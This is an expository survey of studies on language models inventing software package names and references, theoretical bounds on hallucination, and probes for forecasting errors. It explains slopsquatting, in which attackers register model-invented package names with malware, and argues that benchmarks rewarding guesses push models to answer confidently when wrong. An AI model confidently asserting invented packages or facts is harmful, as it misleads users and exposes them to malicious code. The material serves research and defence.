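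The lookup still needs care, because the name that installs a package can differ from the name that loads it in code. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of Pillow, which programmers install as Pillow but import as PIL. Some modules also come with the programming language and need no installation. In one comparison in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting these built-in modules as inventions would have raised the invention rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

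Registries also change, because anyone can register an unclaimed name. An attacker who knows which names models invent can publish malware under one of them and wait for programmers to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, and they withhold most of the names they find to help prevent it.

### Asking the same question ten times

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. There were 205,474 distinct invented names,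 each mentioned about twice on average.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came up more than once for 58% of the prompts (all ten times for 43% and two to nine times for 15%). It came up exactly once for 3% and never for 39%.

If every name had a 50% chance of recurring on each run, only about one in 1,000 would appear in all ten runs, and about as few would appear in none. Invented names must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, with some being the model's regular answer to a prompt and others one-offs.

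The test makes inventions look more stable than they are overall. A name that a model gives on 90% of runs is nine times as likely to appear in the first run as a name it gives on 10%, so stable names are overrepresented among those researchers have already seen. This bias isn't a problem for a forecaster who also starts from names already seen.

The effects of sampling settings fit this division. Restricting the models to their most probable tokens did not reduce the invention rate but raised it slightly, as one would expect if many inventions are the most probable answer. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, had little effect on the OpenAI models up to 1 but sharply increased their inventions between 1 and 2, presumably by adding one-offs.

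Spracklen and colleagues also took real and invented names that four models had produced and asked the models whether each was a valid Python package. Three models classified more than 75% of their own names correctly. The fourth, CodeLlama 7B, classified most names as valid. A model can therefore reject a name that it would produce on its own, so asking it about supplied names is a poor way to find out which names it will produce.

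Different models mostly invented different names. Of the distinct invented names, 81% came from only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same families and had presumably learned from much of the same text. But this figure counts each name once, however often it appeared. A name that appeared only once in the study could not have come from two models, so the 81% partly reflects how many such names there were.

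### Five models in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts once on each of five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov looked up every candidate name in the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as invented if no such package existed when the model gave it. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, which corrects earlier counts.

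| | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Invented mentions | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1,098 | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 1,407 | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 1,625 | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1,251 | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 982 | 31.51% |

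GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, largely because almost a third of its answers contained no usable code.

All five rates per mention lie between 3.59%, the best result from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo), and 5.2%, that year's average for commercial models. The leading commercial models have therefore improved little on this measure, although DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has caught up with them. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. Small open models still do far worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that 63.1% of the Rust packages recommended by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not exist.

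Churilov compared two models' inventions by dividing the number of distinct names both invented by the number either invented, the measure Wang and colleagues applied to Wikipedia articles. The average over the ten pairs of models was 0.219. At that average, two models that invented equally many names would each share about 36% of their names with the other. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, with 344 names in common out of 1,005 (0.342). The two Claude models overlapped much less (0.176), so sharing a developer does not make models invent the same names.

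All five models invented 104 of the names, far more than the ten or so one would expect if every name were equally likely to be shared. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 distinct names. If each had an independent 36% chance of turning up in each of the other four models, only 1.7% of them (0.36⁴), or about ten, would turn up in all four. Some names must be much more likely to be invented than others, just as some lures are more likely to fool people.

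The five models invented 2,282 distinct names and mentioned them 6,363 times. The 104 names that all five models invented make up only 4.6% of the distinct names but account for 2,699 of the mentions, or 42%. They averaged 26 mentions each, compared with 1.7 for the rest. Some of this concentration is expected, because a name invented by all five models must have at least five mentions, but that minimum accounts for only 520 of the 2,699.

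This may also explain why the 2024 study found so little overlap between models. Most distinct names are rare and come from one model, but the few common names make up a large part of what users see. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those contained malware.

### Why would several models invent the same name?

Churilov suggests two explanations. The first is shared training text. If tutorials and forum posts call a package by an informal name or the name of one of its modules, every developer that collects those pages will train its model on the same wrong name. The second is that models extend a naming convention too far.

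Churilov's example of the second is Ember, a framework for building websites. Ember's modules are named like separate npm packages but come only as part of its main package. All five models named four of these modules, which account for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared npm names. The example doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the module names also occur in real code that models train on. Some of the 148 mentions may not be errors, because Churilov's count includes JavaScript import statements, and an Ember program can correctly import these modules.

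Packages for the Go programming language are a clearer case of models following a naming convention without having memorized a name. These packages are usually named by web address, often one on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models followed this convention, but that more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave were invented.

A naming convention alone is unlikely to make five models choose the same name. The task also has to have one obvious candidate. For example, if a programmer wants to connect Python to a well-known service, the natural guess combines the two names. Shared training text could explain agreement on a name that nobody would guess.

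Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package, meaning that adding, deleting or changing one character gives a real name. These 54 account for 58% of the mentions of shared names. This may not show that models slightly distort real names, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so many short strings will be one edit from a real name by chance. At two edits, 81 of the 104 names match, a figure Churilov considers uninformative. There is no comparison with the share of the other 2,178 invented names that are one edit from a real one.

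The 2024 results suggest the share would be lower. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names in that study were within two edits of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. But PyPI was smaller then, and different models produced those names, so the gap does not show that shared names are closer to real ones.

Spracklen and colleagues also tested two specific sources of invented names. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages, so models sometimes take a name from the wrong language. Only 0.17% were the names of packages that had disappeared from PyPI.

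Researchers could compare the explanations by searching a public training corpus for the 104 names. Names that older tutorials already treat as packages could have come from shared text, while names absent from the corpus must have another source, most likely a convention. The search would not settle every case, because tutorial writers may have followed the same convention as the models.

### Invented references

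Invented scholarly references seem to recur less often than invented packages. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics, repeated each request three times, and looked up the results in three databases.

| Where the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
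| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or more of the three runs | 88.9% |

Naser concludes that real references recur because training text anchors them, while invented ones vary from run to run. The pattern is probably real, but the figures may overstate it, because Naser also ran prompts that gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. The overall share of unmatched references, 41.7%, is lower than the share for either kind of open request (55.0% for influential older papers and 74.1% for recent ones), so the total appears to include those prompts. If the agreement figures also include them, some titles recurred and were real simply because they were on the list.

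The matching rule was also strict. Of the references Naser counted as invented, 58.3% narrowly missed the threshold for a match. A follow-up check of 75 such near matches found that almost all were real, so some of the recurring titles without a match are probably real papers cited with incorrect details.

These percentages also differ from the package studies' figures because they measure the chance that a recurring title is real, not the chance that an invented one recurs. If half of a model's distinct titles came up in more than one run, 11.1% of that half and 71.4% of the other half would be unmatched, so about 13% of all unmatched titles would have recurred. The true figure depends on how many titles recurred overall, which Naser does not report. Churilov likewise does not report how many real packages all five models named, so invented packages might also be rare exceptions among the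 names that all five models gave.

Length is one likely reason for the difference. If a model answering the same prompt again has an 80% chance of repeating each word, a two-word package name would recur 64% of the time, but a ten-word title only 11%. A model may also express the same idea in slightly different words, which counts as a new title.

Models sometimes invent the same title more than once. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT, when asked again, gave the same invented titles but with different years and identification numbers.

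Parts of an invented reference can also be predictable when the whole is not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Many of the invented references named authors who matched no known researcher. Where the named authors did match real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those credited on comparable real references. A forecaster could therefore expect an invented reference to name a prominent researcher in the field, without knowing its title.

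Different models also make up references in a similar style, even when they do not make up the same ones. Naser trained a classifier on features such as the number of authors and the wording of the journal name, without any database lookup. It separated matched from unmatched references with an AUROC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on models left out of its training.

An invented reference can recur in published papers because people copy it, so its presence in many papers is not evidence that many models invented it independently. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found 739 invalid references in 604 of 56,381 computer science papers, and saw errors spread from one paper to another. The problem is older than language models. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the blogger aarontay, describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar.

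Zhao and colleagues' count probably misses many of the references that recur most. They treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with the same title, so a widely copied invention would not be counted as fabricated. In a separate check, they found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Future models may train on those papers, and several models could then give the same nonexistent reference because it was in their training data.

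### Questions about made-up concepts

Models can also agree about things they were told to invent. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models make up concepts in 17 academic subjects. For each concept, the model wrote a multiple-choice question with four options and marked one as correct. One question was about a celestial event in the sacred texts of the "Zorban faith". Another model then had to answer after seeing only the question and its options.

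The score averaged 54% across all pairs of models, whereas one might expect 25%, since no answer is really correct. It rose to 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, although the second model never saw the paragraph. These scores exclude questions the second model refused to answer. The exclusion matters most for models that often refused, such as Claude 3 Opus, which answered only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph.

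Some of the agreement came from clues in the options. In the questions based on a paragraph, the marked answer was usually the longest, but always choosing the longest would not give 86%. Choosing the answer to which an open model assigned the highest probability as free text matched the marked answer in about a third of the questions without a paragraph and about half of those with one. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions scored well below the models.

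Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models' training text is responsible. Older models scored at or just above chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Two newer ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters did well even before they were trained to follow instructions. These results rule out size and instruction training as the main causes, but the older and newer models differ in other ways.

The result is weaker evidence that models invent the same names than the paper's title suggests. Each question supplied the made-up concept and four possible answers, so a model might pick the answer another model would mark as correct even if it would never invent the Zorban faith itself. To measure shared invention directly, researchers would have to ask each model for many made-up concepts and count how often the same names came up.

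### Forecasting from earlier inventions

Once a model has invented a package name, we can estimate how likely it is to repeat that name when given the same prompt. As with the visual Mandela effect, we can do this without knowing the cause. Spracklen and colleagues' published figures imply that the name would reappear in about half of later runs. A second appearance makes the forecast much stronger, because a name that appeared in one of the ten repeat runs also appeared in any given other repeat more than 90% of the time.

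Different models can also invent the same names. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names, and exactly four of the five invented another 128. So when four of the models had invented a name, the fifth had too in 80% of cases, averaged over which model is left out. Predicting one model's inventions from the other four would probably work less well with a different set of prompts, because the models all answered the same ones.

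That forecast covers almost 40,000 prompts. On average, each model mentioned each of the 104 names about five times, or once in 7,700 prompts. Predicting when a name will appear requires knowing which tasks produce it, and one answer per prompt is too few to measure that reliably.

Knowing that a prompt causes errors does not tell us which name a model will give, either. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.3 70B 85 prompts on which a smaller Llama model had repeatedly recommended packages that their detector flagged. The larger model also failed on 71 of them (84%). This is good evidence that related models fail on the same questions, though many of the prompts were designed to provoke errors. But Raj and Sahu did not report how often the two models gave the same name, and about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI.

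Recurrence is least useful for rare names. Names that at most four of the five models invented make up 58% of Churilov's invented mentions, and most of these names came up only once or twice. Recurrence also cannot predict a name that no model has produced yet. Closeness to real names narrows the search very little, since a ten-character package name has more than 700 possible variants one edit away, and PyPI alone has 857,000 names. These studies offer no way to identify any of the 104 names before a model invents it, whereas Deese could identify "needle" before anyone had falsely recalled it.

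## Can the errors be forecast before the model answers?

The overall error rate should be the easiest thing to forecast, because the forecaster doesn't need to know any of the names. It also has the most developed mathematical theory, which links the rate to how many facts appear just once in the training text.

### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model that hasn't read the date has to guess. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document, and that the model writes without a prompt.

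Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same sources will then give birthdays that are missing from the text, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that only repeated birthdays from the text would leave out that 20%, so a model that imitates the sources closely must produce new birthdays about as often as they do. Nearly all of these new birthdays will be false, because the model has no way to distinguish the true ones and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

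The birthdays that appear once in the training text help to estimate how many birthdays the text lacks, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

This kind of close imitation is called calibration. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A calibrated language model produces statements roughly as often as they occur in real text, on average over statements to which it assigns the same probability.

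Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer prompts and may say "I don't know". They treated the model as a judge that accepts any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. They then proved that its error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. For facts like birthdays, this leads to

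error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are the only one to answer their question, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. With s at 20%, E at 364 and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 18.0% if there are 100 million examples, and 7.7% if there are one million. With only 10,000 examples the right-hand side is negative, so the formula rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about s when N is large, so nobody can raise this bound much.

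### How far the bound applies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by training very simple models on 10,000 statements about films. These models choose each item in a statement based on the item before it. As the share of statements that appeared only once rose from zero to 100%, the share of false output rose from about zero to about 50%. The bound still holds because the models also became less calibrated.

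Small transformer models trained on made-up biographies showed a similar relation, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns did not try to turn it into a numerical forecast. They also found that repeating 5% of the training examples late in training made one model hallucinate about 40% less, without changing the share of once-seen facts. A forecaster would therefore need to know what text a model was trained on and how it was trained, and developers keep both secret for most commercial models.

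The bound also constrains only calibrated models. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have not had this extra training. They point out that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up answers in a fixed set and otherwise output "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually rules nothing out.

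The theory also assumes that prompts resemble those in the training data, but a prompt containing an invented name may not. Kalai and Vempala explicitly exclude prompts such as one that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". We therefore can't use the bound to predict how often a model will accept an invented name in a prompt.

The other gap concerns publications. Most papers are mentioned several times, on their authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason why training on text should make models invent references, although models often do. In a later version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network may simply store titles less reliably than a database does.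 The same could be true of software packages, since popular ones appear in a lot of code.

Theories about limited memory address this gap more directly. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows how a model with too little memory to keep every fact in its training data can get some of them wrong. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a system that must tell random facts from non-facts with limited memory. The system achieves the lowest average loss, the quantity that training minimizes, by accepting every fact with high confidence and some non-facts with the same confidence.

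One design that comes close to this limit uses hashing, which scrambles each item into a short code. If such a system compares an invented name's five-bit code with one stored code, the two match by chance one time in 32, and the system then accepts the name. If language models worked like this, each would accept a fixed set of invented names, but nobody could tell which ones from how they look. But real names are not random, and different models invent some of the same packages, which suggests that patterns in names matter.

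Even where the bound holds, it does not predict which error a model will make. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. The real date is in autumn. The theory makes an error on this question unsurprising, but it does not distinguish among the 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues also asked three models for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title, one of which was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games". All three titles suited a computer scientist, so the subject was much easier to predict than the exact title.

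### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess, even though later training can make them abstain, because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore averages a quarter of a point by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

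On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but ranked slightly below o4-mini on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a right answer earns 1 point, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

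The incentive is real, but counting benchmarks doesn't show how much it contributes to any model's error rate. A developer can also reward abstention in training and still report ordinary accuracy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, so a model that behaves well when a penalty is stated may not do so on everyday questions.

The argument also applies less directly to invented names. If a test includes such names and counts abstention as correct, even all-or-nothing grading favors abstaining. For the argument to hold, models would have to carry over a habit of guessing from questions that do have answers. This is plausible, since a model often can't tell the two kinds of question apart. But the habit would make the model more willing to accept invented names in general, and would not help predict which ones it will accept.

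### How well known is the name?

The obvious way to predict which questions a model will get wrong is to check how often their subjects appear in its training text. Jung and Gonen note that several studies have found that models make up more about rarer subjects. Limited capacity would explain this. According to *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), some theorists argue that a model with limited capacity prioritizes common knowledge over rare facts.

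Researchers rarely have the training text, so they use substitutes such as citations or Wikipedia page views. These are poor predictors of whether models will recognize a particular name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, which tested 36 models on 4,685 entities, found that citations and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in how many models recognized a researcher. On average, 87% of the models recognized an open-source software project, 40% a working researcher, and 12% a gold medalist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Recognition was even lower for people whose names appear only in a long list of contributors, such as those on the GPT-5 system card (9%). Having a distinctively named product, paper or method seemed to matter.

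Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, looked inside the model instead. They gave it the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and recorded its internal state at the last token of the name. They averaged this over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model, which gives a list of numbers z. A simple classifier called KEEN then predicts the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly:

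predicted share = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z))

where θ is a list of weights learned from other entities. Researchers call a classifier of this kind a probe. Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities with about five questions each, and kept a fifth of the entities for testing. The table shows the correlation between prediction and accuracy on those new entities, across six models.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
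|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.25–0.32 |
| Output of the last fully connected step | 0.49–0.59 |
| Output of the last attention step | 0.50–0.63 |
| Internal state (KEEN) | 0.58–0.68 |

At best, page views explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and KEEN explained about 46%. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few famous entities have enormous counts. When Gottesman and Geva used a logarithm of the counts instead, KEEN still did better in every comparison, but only slightly (0.66 against 0.65) for biographies by the model Vicuna 13B.

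A KEEN probe trained on short questions also predicted the share of correct claims in biographies a model generated, with a correlation of about 0.6, although almost none of the people were in the probe's training set. When Gottesman and Geva trained one model on the Wikipedia articles about certain entities, KEEN's scores for those entities rose and its scores for others tended to fall. The scores therefore reflect changes in the model's knowledge, which page views cannot do.

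All these entities were real, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. A KEEN score predicts an average over several questions, so it would not show which of five questions about a person the model will get wrong. For invented names, the probe would instead need to predict whether the model abstains. Invented names all have a frequency of zero, so only the frequency of their parts could rank them.

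### Does the model know in advance?

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to what it knows, as Kim and colleagues' ratings showed in the first section, so the simpler method of asking the model is unreliable. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* also tested self-reports and concluded that they reflect how well known that type of entity usually is, rather than what the particular model knows.

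A model's decision to search the web may be more revealing, because the model has to judge its own knowledge before answering. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often abstained instead, so not searching doesn't always mean a model is confident.

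Some of this apparent self-knowledge came from the wording. A year or a word such as "recent" appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one of the 200 general questions. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model from −1 to 1 by taking the share of news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, then subtracting the share on which it ignored the gap in its knowledge. The two best models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one. A question about the Delta Air train crash contains no such cue, so a model may be less likely to look it up.

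### Asking twice

Another approach is to ask the same question more than once and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked each model whether its two answers were consistent. The system abstained if they were not. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, one answer | Right, after the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, after the check |
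|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but it also removed 14% to 27% of their right ones. It removed only a third of Claude's wrong answers, perhaps because Claude had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, and its remaining errors may have been more stable. The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it, which supports the argument about grading.

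Agreement among a model's earlier answers can forecast a later one, so this method can't be used before the model has answered at all. Checking for agreement would have caught the three different birthdays, but it would miss the errors whose exact names are easiest to predict, such as the invented package names that models gave every time in Spracklen and colleagues' test.

### Detection while the model writes

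Some methods that look like forecasts need part of the answer, so they are detectors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens.

The training data came from long, detailed answers that models wrote on many subjects, including requests for references and legal cases. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date and citation in these answers and labeled it as supported or not. On new answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe distinguished supported from unsupported items with an AUROC of 0.87. Slightly retraining the model along with the probe raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71.

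Those figures measure agreement with imperfect labels. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate test with planted errors, the labeling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. It also counted anything with too little evidence as invented, so some obscure real names are probably mislabeled.

Probes trained on long answers worked well on short trivia questions, but probes trained on short answers did much worse on long ones. A probe trained on one model could also detect inventions in another model's text, so it can't depend entirely on a signal specific to the model that wrote the text. The text itself may contain clues, or the two models may lack many of the same facts.

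Obeso and colleagues also showed that a system can use the probe's score to abstain partway through an answer. That could protect a user from an invented legal case, but the probe scores a name only after the model has written at least part of it. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier probes that predict errors before or during an answer, often with good results on short questions, but they consider those probes unproven on long, open-ended answers.

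### Detecting doubt instead of errors

A detector can score well overall and still miss the errors that matter most. Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. The table shows how often those seven failed to flag a wrong answer, grouped by how the model behaved when the question was reworded.

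| Missed by the detectors | Confidently wrong every time | Right at least once | Never right, but sometimes admitted doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Labels that include an invitation to say "I don't know" | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Under both sets of instructions, the detectors did best on questions where the model sometimes admitted doubt. Kim and colleagues do not count these cases as hallucinations. When the labels accounted for the invitation to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the errors in which the model stayed confident throughout. These errors are the most similar to that of a model that describes the Delta Air train crash however the question is phrased.

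The comparison has some weaknesses. Persistent confident errors made up only 4% of the errors in the second row, and results varied widely across the seven detectors. Each label also applies to a question rather than a single answer. A model may have given an uncertain answer to one wording but a confident answer to the original question, in which case the detector was right to flag the confident answer. The detectors may therefore be more accurate than Kim and colleagues suggest.

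The source of a method's signal seems to affect what it detects well. Methods that use the wording of the answer were best at detecting admitted doubt and worst at detecting persistent errors. Four methods that use the model's internal activity were better at detecting persistent errors than errors that rewording could correct, regardless of how many paraphrases Kim and colleagues used to label the errors. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it covers only four such methods and two models. But the pattern makes sense, because a confidently worded answer shows no sign of doubt.

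None of these questions involved invented names. The right response to an invented name is to admit doubt, so a detector that gives doubtful answers the highest scores would flag the good answers and miss many of the bad ones.

### Forecasting a particular name

No study seems to have estimated the probability that a model will err on each of a set of newly invented names, then tested those estimates against the model's answers. Several findings could contribute to such a forecast.

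The closest evidence comes from programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested models on coding requests that they could not properly fulfill, many of which involved things that do not exist. The share of requests for which models made something up depended strongly on the kind of thing:

| Nonexistent item | All models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
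| Rust packages | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI packages (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java interfaces | 33% | 15% |

The order was the same for the largest models as for all models, unlike in PhantomBench, where diseases could be riskier than festivals for one model and less risky for another. Someone who always predicted that a model would accept a nonexistent npm package would be right 94% of the time, but only because models accept them so often.

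The choice of model explained 15% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of request explained more than twice as much. Ten of the twelve requests with nonexistent npm packages fooled at least 16 models. A name that has fooled many models will therefore probably fool another. This helps forecast how a new model will respond to an old name, but a new name would first have to be tested on other models. Twelve requests are also too few to show what distinguishes those ten names from the other two.

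Similarity to a real name does not predict errors consistently. In PhantomBench, models accepted an invented name slightly more often if it was similar to the real name it came from. But in *Refusing the Impossible*, models were about seven times more likely to fabricate information about a correctly spelled fictional package than to accept a misspelled real one. A misspelling may be close enough to a familiar name for the model to detect the difference. The names most likely to cause errors might then be those that follow the usual pattern without closely resembling any one real package, but nobody appears to have measured error rates across the whole range of similarity.

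For names that a model produces itself, the best source of candidates is still the names that it or other models have already invented.

Brzezinka's results for the later layers of Gemma 4 suggest that internal activity could distinguish between supplied names that look equally plausible. A probe that read this activity could make a forecast for an individual name that nobody had tested. But it would need access to the model's internals, and it could make the forecast only after the model had processed the whole question, just before it began to answer.

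## How should such forecasts be tested?

A fair test fixes the names, the forecasts and the scoring rules before the model answers. In a hypothetical test with 200 invented names, a forecaster flags the 20 that a particular model seems most likely to treat as real. The model then asserts that 20 of the 200 exist, including 12 of the flagged ones. With so few errors to predict, small flaws in the design can change the result a lot.

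### Drawing the names

The names should come from a rule that the testers write down in advance, because names picked by hand depend on what the picker finds convincing. *Refusing the Impossible* used handwritten requests, and models accepted its nonexistent JavaScript packages far more often than most models accepted PhantomBench's machine-made names. The subjects and models differed too, so we can't tell how much the choice of names contributed.

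A rule can also produce families of similar names. Jung and Gonen made two variants of each real term, replacing the first half of its words in one and the second half in the other. They also let up to 20 entities share a stock phrase such as "Battle for". If a forecaster studies a model's answers about some names before forecasting its answers about others, each family should be entirely in one group or the other. Otherwise, a forecaster who has only noticed that the model treats any "Battle for" name as real will seem able to forecast its answers about new names.

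When the model produces the names itself, the forecaster has to submit a list of candidates before the testers collect new answers. Invented names missing from the list count as errors the forecaster failed to predict.

### Checking that the names do not exist

Jung and Gonen ran two extra checks on 2,260 of their names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Google Search, identified 104 (4.6%) as existing. Jung and Gonen also searched their corpus for variants with the same meaning and found at least one for 156 names (6.9%). The second figure is probably too high, because 13 of the 42 such names they inspected had variants that meant something else. When they left out either group, none of the 64 hallucination rates they recalculated changed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

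Forecasts for individual names are more sensitive to such mistakes. In the hypothetical test, 4.6% of the 200 names would mean that about nine were real. If the model correctly recognized all nine, almost half of its 20 apparent errors would be correct answers. A forecaster who flags plausible names would also tend to flag those nine, and would get credit for predicting errors the model didn't make.

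Churilov's corrections show how large the problem can be for software packages. Earlier versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, although the models answered in April 2026. The fourth version checked the live registries instead, and every model's invention rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model answered, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The reported number of names that all five models invented fell from 127 to 104.

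The date of the check matters because names can start or stop referring to something. A check in November alone would have counted 25 invented names as real, because someone had registered them after the models answered. At least 23 other suggested names had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed. A model that suggests one of those names may be reproducing it from training data rather than inventing it.

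A search can also find many mentions of something that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) describes one example, "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. It apparently arose when software scanned two papers from the 1950s and joined words from neighboring columns. It later turned up in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. A filter that looks for exact matches would class the phrase as real, so testers need to read what a search finds. They should leave out names when they can't tell whether the thing named exists, as Churilov did.

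### Adding real names

Including real names in a test shows whether a model declines because a name seems fictitious or for some unrelated reason. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tested an agent that looks up African businesses. The agent had no function for verifying a single named company, so it ended 45 of 66 verification requests without doing any research, and the scoring counted those replies as abstentions. They included 19 of the 24 fictitious companies. Scored on fictitious companies alone, the agent would seem to have detected those 19, but it never declined a fictitious company after searching for it.

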